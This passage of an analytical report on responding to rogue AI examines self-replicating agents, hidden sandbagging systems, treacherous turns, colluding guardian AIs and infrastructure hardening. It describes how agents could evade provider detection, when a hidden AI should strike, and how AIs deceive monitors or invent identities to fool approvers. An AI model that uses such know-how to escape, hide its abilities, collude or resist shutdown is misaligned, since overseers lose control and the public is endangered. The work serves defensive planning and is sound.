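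The hardware limit might not last. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable system could run more cheaply by training a smaller model to imitate it, or by switching to a different model. But Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to replicate by teaching its offspring. A smaller imitation would presumably also be less capable. For now, an escaped model probably needs a complete copy of its weights and the hardware to run them to keep its full abilities.

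### Populations that spread

The growth formula best fits a large population of replicating agents with modest capabilities. They run on thousands of machines, and new copies replace the ones that defenders remove. Early on, defenders have a window of d × log₂(N∗/N₀) to respond. After that, it is unclear whether such agents could cause a catastrophe or would only be a permanent nuisance.

A large population also creates problems for the replicators. Renting a chip for each of 10,000 copies would cost $10,000 to $20,000 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Stealing that much money, or breaking into that many machines, leaves more evidence for investigators to find. Governments might hold the population to a small share of the world's computing power without ever eradicating it, and that could still be a successful response.

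Defenders may have less time to respond as an outbreak continues, because the agents could switch to stronger public models when companies release them, or could evolve. Hintze found that small language models can replicate under natural selection, improving and adapting to narrow niches. If faster-spreading variants become more common, d shrinks during the outbreak. But selection also lowered the models' mutation rates, and a language model can set its own rate to zero, which Hintze thinks may limit its evolution.

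A halt to legitimate AI development would give a population of modest rogue agents time to catch up, unless governments also restricted the agents' access to compute. Today these agents would have to compete with companies that have far more compute and better models. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, those companies would stop advancing, but the rogue agents would have no reason to stop.

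Some agents could spread without copying any weights. An agent's behavior can depend largely on its instructions and memory files. If it copies those files to a new account and rents a model there, the new copy can pursue the same aims. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* would not count this as self-replication, because its definition requires an agent to copy its weights, code and software environment. This distinction matters less to defenders than how fast the agent can spread. The weights in the Palisade experiment were about 119 gigabytes, whereas instructions can be small enough to email.

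Agents of this kind can multiply very quickly, but while they rent their models they depend on companies that can shut them out. A model provider can search its accounts for instructions that the agents have in common and close many accounts at once. If providers share what they find, others can do the same. This may be the best case for response, because a small number of organisations can stop the growth.

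The advantage disappears if the agents switch to public models on machines they control. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded public weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, instead of copying weights from its current machine, without being prompted to. An agent that carries only its instructions and downloads a model wherever it arrives would copy quickly and not depend on any provider. The instructions could also change from copy to copy until providers had no common pattern to search for.

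### Threats with little or no usable time

A system that hides until it can win might leave defenders years to respond. It could behave well throughout that time while people gave it more responsibility, and they could easily have shut it down at any point. Defenders respond too late in this case because they take too long to notice the threat. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from, and that monitoring is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

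There is some evidence that models could conceal their abilities. AISI confirmed that models can deliberately perform badly on tests when prompted to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It had not caught a model doing so deliberately without such a prompt. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", partly because nobody knows whether the behaviour in experiments reflects real goals or is a response to artificial prompts.

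Waiting is also risky for the hidden system. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks. It might act before it is ready, fail, and give defenders a warning. This would be most likely if developers replace models often and the system expects its successor to have different aims.

When a rogue AI does its harm through a single irreversible act, the time to respond ends when it acts. Suppose an agent persuades a laboratory worker to make and release a dangerous pathogen. One copy of the agent is enough, so N₀ and N∗ are both 1, log₂(1) is 0, and the growth formula gives a window of zero. After the release, doctors and public health agencies could still fight the disease, but shutting down every data centre on Earth would not remove the pathogen.

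Any useful time to respond comes during the preparations, when the agent has to find a willing person, obtain materials and get access to equipment. Other people may notice each of these steps. Gruetzemacher recommends regulation to monitor bioengineering equipment, which would also hinder human terrorists. A system that already had trusted access to an automated laboratory would give other people much less to notice.

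Slow dependence, in which people gradually lose the ability to take decisions back from AI, leaves plenty of time to respond, and the AI systems may not be resisting anyone. But people may not use that time, because each step can look sensible to those taking it. For example, a hospital that replaces its schedulers with software saves money this year, and it learns how hard it is to find new schedulers only when the software fails.

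The inequality fails here because no alarm prompts anyone to decide, and a reversal gets more expensive over time. Organisations could create their own trigger, for example by running without their AI systems for one day a year and treating failure as a reason to hire people back. Such exercises would cost money every year to prevent a harm nobody has yet seen, so managers may well cancel them.

### Gruetzemacher's two matrices

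Gruetzemacher sorts incidents with two matrices, one for adversarial systems and the other for accidents. Both use systemic entrenchment, meaning how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. The adversarial matrix combines this with strategic capability:

| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Self-exfiltration window | Rogue AI |
| **Low capability** | Nuisance rogue | ARA swarm |

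The self-exfiltration window is the short period after a highly capable system becomes independent but before it sets up backup copies or spreads widely. During this period, the system still depends on computers and networks that defenders can identify. "Rogue AI", used here more narrowly than usual, means a sophisticated and entrenched system that seeks power, may control money or physical assets, and prepares for attempts to contain it. An ARA (autonomous replication and adaptation) swarm is a scattered population of modestly capable replicators. A nuisance rogue may resist shutdown and do considerable harm, but lacks the ability or access to be seriously hard to contain.

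The matrix for accidents replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly systems are coupled:

| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast, tightly coupled** | Cascade event | Emergent autonomous dynamics |
| **Slow, loosely coupled** | Sub-LOC | Slow capture |

A cascade event is a runaway reaction among AI systems, like a flash crash on a stock market. Emergent autonomous dynamics are similar, but involve AI systems that are deeply embedded in several kinds of infrastructure and start to coordinate or reinforce one another without anyone intending it. Slow capture is the gradual dependence described earlier. Sub-LOC ("sub-loss of control") means oversight has weakened but can still be restored in a straightforward way. Combining speed and coupling in one row is awkward because Gruetzemacher defines a cascade event as spreading across loosely coupled systems.

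The most useful part of the scheme is the boundary between the self-exfiltration window and an entrenched rogue AI. Before that boundary, even a very capable system is still vulnerable, so a government that would otherwise hesitate to disconnect a server on thin evidence has a reason to act quickly. A similar conclusion follows from the growth formula, with the number of copies as a rough measure of entrenchment.

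The scheme works less well for the pathogen case. An agent on one rented server has low entrenchment, so it belongs in the self-exfiltration window if it is very capable, or among the nuisance rogues if it is not. Defenders can probably still contain the agent, as both labels suggest, but that will not help if it has already arranged to release the pathogen. Neither matrix measures whether people can undo the harm.

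A hidden system is hard to classify because responders can't see how capable or entrenched it is. If it performs badly on tests and has concealed its other copies, they will mistake it for a nuisance rogue and respond too gently. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so the matrices are more useful for matching responses to known threats than for identifying an unknown one.

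Agents that spread as instructions can move between cells within a day. They may be highly capable while they rent the best available model. If the provider closes their accounts, they may have to switch to a weaker public model, which would make them more like an ARA swarm. Cutting them off from strong models could therefore make them less dangerous but harder to eradicate.

Responders may also be unable to tell an accident from an adversary, since Gruetzemacher acknowledges that emergent autonomous dynamics can resemble adversarial action. They would then struggle to choose between his quick-reset circuit breakers and his longer-lasting measures. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, they may restore its network connection after a short pause. The opposite mistake may keep essential services offline for weeks unnecessarily. The cautious choice is to disconnect first and delay the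 reset until they know more, but that is acceptable only when people's lives don't depend on the disconnected system.

Gruetzemacher concedes that recognising the difference during an incident is very important and that his framework does not explain how to do it. He also leaves out international coordination, though he thinks no single country could manage a widely distributed system without getting help or violating other countries' sovereignty. Negotiating with another government could delay a decision until it is too late to respond, even when there had seemed to be plenty of time.

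Estimates of the time available to respond to each threat can only be rough, and those for replicators depend on a doubling time that nobody has measured outside a laboratory.

| Threat | How fast does it grow? | Can anyone see it before it strikes? | What do defenders control? | Can people undo the harm? | Likely window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that oversteps during a task | It doesn't | Yes, if someone reads the logs in time | The whole run | Usually | Minutes to hours, until the run ends |
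| Rogue deployment in a developer's data centre | May be large from the start | Partly, unless it tampers with monitoring | All the hardware and power | Mostly, until weights leave or it alters later models | Depends on how long it stays hidden and inside |
| A few freshly escaped copies | Limited by suitable hardware | Perhaps, through large transfers or unusual rentals | Rented servers and payments | Mostly | Short, perhaps hours to weeks |
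| Large population of modest replicators | Unknown outside laboratories | Increasingly, as it spreads | Rented chips and money, but few hacked home devices | Damage often yes, but some copies may remain | For 10 to 10,000 copies, about 10 days with daily doubling or 70 with weekly |
| Agents that spread as instructions and memory files | Potentially very fast | Yes, by model providers | Accounts on rented models, but not public models | Mostly | Longer while they rent models, shorter once they run public ones |
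| System that hides until it can win | It can wait | Little, unless it acts too early | Almost everything at first | No, after a decisive strategic advantage | Possibly years, with little or no warning |
| Single irreversible act | It needs no growth | Only the preparations | Materials, equipment and access | No | Closes at the act |
| Slow dependence | Over years | Yes, but with no clear moment of alarm | Almost everything at first, less each year | With growing difficulty | Years, but nothing triggers action |

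## The argument that a capable rogue AI cannot be contained

Some people think response would always fail against a sufficiently capable rogue AI. Their argument combines points from several authors and has four premises:

1. The system would hide its aims until resistance was useless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI with hostile aims cooperates because cooperation is its best way to gain power, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win.
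2. Once it escaped, it could copy itself faster than people could act. It might not even need to be cleverer than people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources than they do.
3. It could find attacks that defenders have not imagined. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by means nobody can specify in advance.
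4. Loyal AI systems would not stop it. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that attack is often easier than defence, that people would not trust even good AIs with enough power, and that responsible people would hesitate to use their AIs aggressively.

The conclusion is that response would fail, so prevention has to succeed every time.

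A rogue AI could still escape containment even if one premise is false. For example, it could reveal itself too early and still stay ahead of defenders. But each false premise gives defenders a chance to contain it, contrary to the argument's conclusion.

### Whether the system would wait until it could win

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Joe Carlsmith says that an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. This comparison depends on how likely the AI is to succeed if it goes rogue, how much it wants power, how much it dislikes failure, and how satisfied it would be if it kept cooperating.

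Bostrom's premise concerns the timing of this choice. Suppose a hidden system counts success as 1, and counts both failure and being replaced as 0. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability p. If it waits until it is ready, it succeeds with a higher probability P, but only if nobody replaces it first, which has probability s. It does better to wait as long as

s × P > p

If P is 90% and the system is sure to survive until then, it will wait unless its chance of success today is above 90%. If the developer has an 80% chance of replacing it first, s is 20% and waiting gives it only an 18% chance of success. The system should then act now even if its chance of success is 20%, although four out of five such attempts would fail and expose it to the people it was hiding from. This is the reasoning behind Gruetzemacher's suggestion that a system facing replacement may take significant risks.

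A system can also misjudge its chances. If it estimates a 50% chance of success when the real chance is 5%, it will probably strike too soon. An AI that is good at programming may not be equally good at predicting how governments will react to an attack, especially since it can't practise.

There are two good replies. First, if successive models share the same hostile aim, the current one loses little by being switched off, because it can leave the attack to a later, stronger model. Second, early failures mostly expose systems that are impatient or have poor judgment. A developer who removes those and carries on may end up with a system that is patient and has good judgment, and may also feel safer because the failures have stopped.

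So early, failed attempts seem fairly likely if many different systems go rogue over several years, but nobody should count on one from any particular system. And a failed attempt would help only if people understood it and changed what they were doing.

### Copying a file and gaining power

The second premise is right about how quickly a model's files can be copied. The small models in Palisade's experiment copied themselves in under an hour, and larger ones would not take much longer over a good connection. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 10 terabytes. A link that carries one gigabyte a second could transfer it in just under three hours.

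Running the copy is harder. The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this model would need at least 125 of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so it would need 16 servers. At $1 to $2 an hour per chip, running a single copy would cost about $3,000 to $6,000 a day. The escaped system needs this equipment before it can do anything, and it starts without money, a legal identity or allies.

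A rogue system with 128 chips would then have to double its holdings about 13 times to match a developer with a million. Each doubling would give somebody another chance to notice. The time it takes to copy a file is almost no help in estimating how long this growth would take.

A very capable system might still avoid containment. It could earn money by working online, and people might help it because they sympathised or did not know whom they were working for. It could also need only a few chips if it used them well, since one copy that finds an exploitable weakness in a bank's software could pay for many others.

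The more serious reply is that a rogue deployment does not need to escape. The companies that sell AI services would make most of the copies, and if those copies shared a hostile aim, they would already have chips, electricity and customers who depend on them. Scarce hardware slows an escaped copy, but it also makes the developer's data centre the best place for a rogue system to stay.

The objection therefore works well against a lone escaped model and badly against one that people have deployed everywhere.

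### Attacks nobody has imagined

An ordinary chess player can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that people can reasonably expect a superintelligence to win even if they can't say how.

Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty in restricting what an advanced AI can do. People cannot plan in advance against a strategy that none of them could have thought of. Watching the system does not solve the problem either if people would not recognise its strategy as dangerous while it was under way.

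Even defenders as clever as the attacker can have this problem. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The hired robber could have thought of any particular theft, but there may be far too many to block.

Carlsmith says this is why writers on AI safety have traditionally distrusted attempts to keep a superintelligence locked in a sandbox, and he quotes Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out". The prediction is about a system that has not escaped yet, and sandboxing such a system is a common form of prevention. If Bostrom is right, the premise counts against sandboxing as much as it counts against response, and the only reliable prevention is not to build the system.

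The objection is that intelligence does not remove physical limits or supply missing information. A system cannot work out what is in a locked notebook it has never seen. Cells in a laboratory take time to grow, and a factory needs steel, electricity and land. Even an attack that nobody has imagined is subject to some of these constraints, so defenders might be able to guard the things every attack needs without predicting the attack itself.

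Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defends humanity's chances in roughly this way. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

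In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) points to defences that work without anyone knowing the pathogen beforehand. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests with immediate results, so that infected people can stay at home, might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Each case of a disease as infectious as measles, which would otherwise infect about 15 people, would then infect fewer than one, and the disease would die out. Monitoring the air for unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it hard for a bioweapon to spread everywhere unnoticed.

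These figures are rough guesses. Multiplying them is valid only if the measures work independently and nearly everyone adopts them. Buterin also admits that the figures do not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either could give an AI the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo went through Buterin's essay (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he had helped write, but he thought humanity's position would still be grim. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected to Buterin's whole approach. He thought that showing particular plans might fail proves little, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan people could come up with.

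Demski is right that a list of blocked attacks is weak evidence of safety. But his reply works against every defence, because he could answer any of them by supposing an attack that nobody can describe. It is more useful to ask how much a successful attack would require. People would have many chances to stop an AI that had to build ten factories, but very few to stop one that needed only a telephone and a willing laboratory worker. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a superintelligence, and the answer could change as laboratories and factories become more automated.

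### Whether loyal AI systems would stop it

Physical limits help only if somebody capable is guarding them, and the guards against a superintelligence would probably have to include other AIs. But Byrnes expects that in many scenarios, powerful, good artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would fail to protect the world from bad AGI.

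His most familiar reason is the imbalance between attack and defence. An attacker can pick the weakest target, while defenders must protect all of them. If success in one area is enough, for example releasing a pathogen that kills most people, excellent computer security will not make up for poor biological defences.

A less obvious problem is trust. To protect a country, a loyal AI might need access to its power stations, laboratories and private computers, and it might have to act within seconds. A rogue AI would seek the same access and freedom to act, and the owners can't be certain which kind they have. Cautious people would therefore restrict their AI, while a reckless developer's escaped system would operate without restrictions.

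The law adds to this handicap. A rogue AI can steal money and break into servers in any country. If a company's loyal AI broke into the same servers to chase it, the company would commit a crime, and a government that did so abroad might start a conflict. A rogue system that gained power by persuasion might not break any law until it was too late to stop it.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees only extreme measures left: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, letting friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct defend the world, or building an enormous defence system after an AI catastrophe has shown the need for it. He considers all three unlikely.

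His account of the legal handicap seems one-sided. Defenders who obey the law can openly get a court order, ask a cloud company to close an account and call the police. A rogue AI has to hide its identity in most of its dealings, and it can't complain to anyone if a human accomplice keeps the money. Governments can also change the law in an emergency, though perhaps not quickly enough.

Buterin's broader objection is that *AI 2027* gives its leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

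He applies the same reasoning to software. An attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finding tool would find many bugs. But if everyone had such a tool, developers would use it before releasing their code, and the most important software would eventually have few bugs left. Similarly, people could resist a superhumanly persuasive AI if they had a slightly weaker one of their own to point out its tricks.

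Barak's argument relies on loyal systems having far more compute than rogue ones. Buterin never says outright that they will have more, and his argument mainly requires that they not be too far behind. He lists three further conditions: the hostile AI must not already control the world's police and other physical security, be able to hack everyone else's defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He also thinks an imperfect defence can still be useful, because a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

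Kokotajlo's main answer is that there may be no loyal system to serve as the second strongest. In his scenario, the leading company wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Others might later learn how to build a loyal AI, but by then the leading AIs could have eliminated their rivals through mergers, regulation or better products.

The defences would also come from AI. Demski pointed out that if the best AIs were all allied against humanity, they could avoid producing any technology that would stop them, or produce poor versions of it. Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought humans might be able to detect this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to.

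Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such evidence meant. He said that critics of OpenAI can already list reforms the company has not made that would limit its power, but this has not created a consensus that the company is evil. He thought employees looking at their AI's list of projects would disagree in the same way. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company has much more power over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the test might work if the entire company distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it.

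Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questioned whether people build defences in time. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of psychosis caused by AI before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The Covid-19 example is contested, since nobody has established that such research caused the pandemic. But his general point is hard to dismiss, because Buterin's defences would have to be in place before the attack, and Buterin admits that some are unrealistic on a short timetable.

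So the fourth premise is strong if the leading systems are disloyal and nobody knows it. It is much weaker if several companies have comparable systems and at least one is loyal, because its owners could use it to build defences and check other companies' AIs. Better technology alone does not settle this, because they would still have to trust the loyal system enough to use it.

### How a lead becomes decisive

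Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on more than it may seem. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead", and Kokotajlo expects that to happen. They disagree about how likely it is that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

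How much a lead is worth depends on how fast everyone is improving. If capability doubles every d months, a system that is L months ahead is stronger by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If capability doubles once a year, an AI with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, and a three-month lead makes it 8 times as capable. This helps to explain why Kokotajlo thinks a loyal AI probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead during such a period. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of each other. Even then, he expects that making an AI loyal would set a company back by more than three months.

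Davidson thought a six-month delay would be fine because factories, robots and other physical infrastructure take years to build. An AI that was ahead in research would still be waiting for most of its weapons when its rival caught up. The factor of 64 measures research ability, and the ability to build things might improve much more slowly.

The formula also assumes a steady doubling time. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that when growth is faster than exponential, even a slight lead gets larger, whereas the ratio between any two AIs stays the same when every AI grows exponentially.

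A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own capability x, so that

dx/dt = k × x²

If one system starts at 1 and another at 0.9, the leader is about 11% ahead. When the leader reaches 10, the follower is at about 4.7. By the time the leader reaches 100, the follower is only at about 8.3, behind by a factor of 12. In reality, growth would slow when it hit a shortage, of chips for example, and the outcome would depend on how soon that happened.

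Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, in which whoever first discovered something like nanotechnology, or a way to multiply its compute by 100, could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. A lead of a few days might then be decisive, if the discoverer could use the discovery at once and rivals couldn't copy it.

No particular ratio makes a lead decisive. If attack took 100 times the resources of defence, a system 64 times stronger than its rivals might still lose, but a twofold lead could be enough if attack took far fewer resources than defence. Rivals can also combine, and under the definition a lead is decisive only if even a coalition would fail. Ten systems, each a fifth as strong as the leader, would together have twice its strength if they were all on the same side and their strengths added up.

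### Guardians that might act together

Carlsmith has examined the hypothesis that only a superintelligent AI agent can keep another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, people who build one superintelligence and want to be safe from it must build more.

He finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true. An AI that is superhuman at one narrow job, such as finding flaws in software, could help protect computers without being an agent that pursues its own goals. People could also use tools whose behaviour they can check for themselves. And some kinds of defence may be easier than attack, in which case a weaker defender would be enough.

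If the hypothesis is true, the guardian AIs create a risk of their own, because a group strong enough to stop a superintelligence is also strong enough to do what the superintelligence would have done. Suppose a government sets four AIs to watch a fifth, and any four of the five can overpower the remaining one. No single AI can take over as long as the others oppose it. But if all five cooperate, nobody can stop them, so each AI can take power just by reaching an agreement with the others.

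Finnveden thought that if several superintelligences existed and none was aligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the resources, since they would have the motive and the ability. Another commenter suggested that one of them might gain more by siding with humanity in exchange for perhaps 80% of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would rig any tool it supplied to check its honesty. Finnveden agreed that the AIs were not certain to cooperate, but he doubted that humanity could credibly offer so much.

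Adding more guardians adds only limited protection, because similar training could give them all the same flaw. Demski thought this would be a problem even with hundreds or thousands of leading companies. Guardians with the same flaw might share a hostile aim from the start, or easily predict one another's actions without communicating. Even without any coordination, humans would be left unprotected if each guardian separately escaped their control.

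People can restrict how guardian AIs communicate, and can test them by planting fake misbehaviour to see whether they report it. Carlsmith is still very uneasy about relying on untrusted AIs to oversee a superintelligence. He would rather have AIs at about human level, whose strategies people can mostly still recognise, do the research that makes the next generation trustworthy. Each generation would help people control its successor. An undetected failure in an early step could spoil all the later ones, but people also have the best chance of catching failures in the early steps.

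### For which systems the argument holds

The argument fails for systems like the replicators in Palisade's experiment. They might be hard to eradicate, but nothing suggests that they could invent an attack beyond human understanding.

For systems at about human level, the outcome depends mostly on where they are. A few escaped copies would face organisations with far more chips, money and people. Karnofsky argues that millions of deployed copies with a shared hostile aim might defeat humanity even if no single copy were brilliant. People could still prevent that by never letting so many copies of one model control important systems, which Carlsmith would call restricting the AI's options. He thinks this approach is most promising for AIs that are not yet superintelligent.

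The outcome is least certain when a superintelligence has loyal rivals that are nearly as capable. Whether it could win depends on how fast the capability gap grows, how the resources needed for attack compare with those needed for defence, and whether the rivals really are loyal. Nobody has measured any of these, because no such system exists yet.

The argument is strongest for a superintelligence that is far ahead of everything else and has no loyal AI opposing it. But in this case it comes close to assuming its conclusion. A system with a decisive strategic advantage is by definition one that nobody can stop, so granting that the rogue AI has this advantage already grants that it cannot be contained. The first premise implicitly makes the same assumption, since it has the AI waiting "until resistance is useless", which presupposes that such a moment will come. If it never comes, the AI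 may keep behaving well.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the related criticism that classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If that assumption is false, an AI has to weigh the chance of failure against what it could get by cooperating, and it is no longer obvious that the AI would attack.

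The premises about copying, unknown attacks and weak defenders still give real reasons to think that some AI could gain a decisive advantage. Those reasons are enough to make it look reckless to build a superintelligence before anyone can control it, but they do not show that such an AI would always be far enough ahead to win.

If response is hopeless against a superintelligence, people must prevent superintelligent rogue AIs and any others that could grow into them before anyone stopped them, but not necessarily every rogue AI. Perfect prevention is also very hard to achieve. If prevention had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be about 40%. If response contained half of those failures, the chance of an uncontained one would fall to about 22%. Anyone who concludes that response is useless therefore has to show that it almost always fails,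 and the four premises show this only for an AI that already has an overwhelming lead.

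## Hardening infrastructure before an attack

Defenders who doubt that they could contain a rogue AI can still make attacks harder for it before it exists. A hospital that fixes the vulnerabilities in its computers is safer from every intruder, so it does not need to know whether the next one will be a criminal, a foreign army or an escaped model. Hardening helps response mainly by giving defenders more time.

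The growth formula gives a rough idea of how much. In the earlier example, agents double every day and defenders have a ten-day window. Suppose the agents spend nearly all of each day searching for machines to break into. If owners repair nine out of ten vulnerable machines, each search takes about ten times as long, so the doubling time rises to about ten days and the response window to about 100.

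This assumes the agents rely on weaknesses that owners know about. Repaired machines are still vulnerable to an agent that can find new weaknesses.

### Limits that apply to any attacker

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 RAND proposal, Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for safeguards that would hold even against an attacker smarter than every defender. They hypothesize that such safeguards are feasible because a superintelligence would still face limits on computation, information and physical action.

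This approach to hardening infrastructure comes from security engineering. Engineers start with primitives, which are building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics, and combine them according to rules called protocols. Practices keep the resulting system usable by people. Engineers use a threat model, an exact statement of what the attacker can do, to assess whether the system is secure enough against that attacker.

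Ordinary encryption relies on a computational limit. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. But a clever attacker would look for a shortcut, and nobody has proved that none exists. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that results in complexity theory mainly concern methods that solve every instance of a problem. The particular instance an attacker faces may have a regularity that makes it easy.

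Limits on information are firmer. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message and used only once. If an attacker intercepts the letters QJX, one possible key turns them into YES, another turns them into CAT, and there is a key for every other three-letter message too. Without the pad, no attacker, however intelligent, can tell which message is real.

A physical limit can be as simple as a switch with no connection to any computer. A program cannot throw that switch unless it gets a person or a robot to do it.

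Vermeer and Heitzenrater combine these limits in a story in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As they give AIvan more abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. With each layer, AIvan needs more time, computing power or energy, and somebody is more likely to notice the attempt.

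Alice and Bob still have to make, carry and store the pad. AIvan's best remaining option may be to persuade one of them to hand it over.

### How much several guardians help

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might get around a protocol by deceiving the people who run it. They expect persuasion to be uncertain and to risk exposure. They would make it harder by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by dividing a secret so that nobody can use it alone.

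Suppose an AI needs approval from three guardians and has a 0.2 chance of persuading each one. If they decide independently, its chance of persuading all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 1 in 125. An AI with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed, but the people who refuse may report it. If half of them do, somebody will report about 78% of attempts. An AI that kept approaching new groups of three until it either succeeded or got reported would succeed only about 1% of the time.

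Nobody knows how likely a superintelligence would be to persuade any one person. If the probability were 0.9, three independent guardians would all give in 73% of the time.

Real colleagues also don't decide independently. They may trust the same manager or believe the same forged message about an emergency. A simple way to model this is to suppose that, with probability c, all the guardians react alike, so that whatever persuades one persuades them all. Otherwise they decide independently. With n guardians, the AI's chance of persuading everyone is

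c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2ⁿ

| Chance that all react alike (c) | Three guardians fail | Ten guardians fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

With three guardians, even a small chance of a shared reaction more than triples the risk. Hiring seven more then reduces the risk very little, because the first term of the formula doesn't depend on the number of guardians.

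An organisation would therefore do better to make its guardians less alike. They could work for different employers, and each could check requests in person with somebody they know. Guardians who rely on the same sources of information could be deceived together. In the security exercise where AISI saw an agent invent online identities, the agent sought one person's approval, but a few invented colleagues could tell the same lie to every guardian. If the guardians were copies of one AI model, c could be close to 1.

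### Objections to the RAND hypothesis

Human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards in the story. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant despite an air gap, which keeps a computer off every outside network. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that such safeguards delay an attack and improve the chance of detecting it. The air gap did delay Stuxnet, since its makers needed a great deal of preparation, but investigators identified the malware only after it had begun to destroy centrifuges, so an air gap also needs people monitoring both sides of it.

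Upgrades are also slow. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has set a ten-year timetable for moving to encryption that resists quantum computers, and according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*, one survey found that 90% of companies were not prepared. The same article describes a planned national defence in which AI agents would look for threats to critical infrastructure, which may take five years. If a superintelligence appeared suddenly before then, it would face mostly the old systems. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. This is a good reason to start now, but it doesn't show that anyone would finish in time.

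Another difficulty is the number of things to protect, including water supplies, chemical plants, weapons stores and vehicles. If 1,000 sites each had a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, and their chances were independent, the chance that all of them would hold would be only 37%. This is one form of the claim that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Governments could reduce the problem by starting with sites where a single failure could kill very large numbers of people, but they would have to identify those sites.

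The hypothesis is weakest against unknown technology. A one-time pad would keep a message secret from an AI that had discovered new physics, as long as the AI could not obtain the pad, but it would not protect a city if the AI used the discovery to build a weapon. Such an attack might bypass the systems the engineers had protected. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could point out that the AI would still need energy and materials, but they cannot say how much, or whether anyone would recognise what it was building.

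Their argument is much stronger before a rogue AI has any such technology. Until then, the AI has to use other people's computers, money and machines, and the owners can make all of these harder to take.

Hardening also works against human attackers, so governments can agree on it without agreeing that a rogue AI is likely. RAND calls investments that help whether or not a new risk materialises "no regret" investments. Gruetzemacher warns that defences designed only for human attackers may be too weak against an AI, and wants lawmakers to plan for an AI adversary from the beginning.

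### AI in cyberattack and defence

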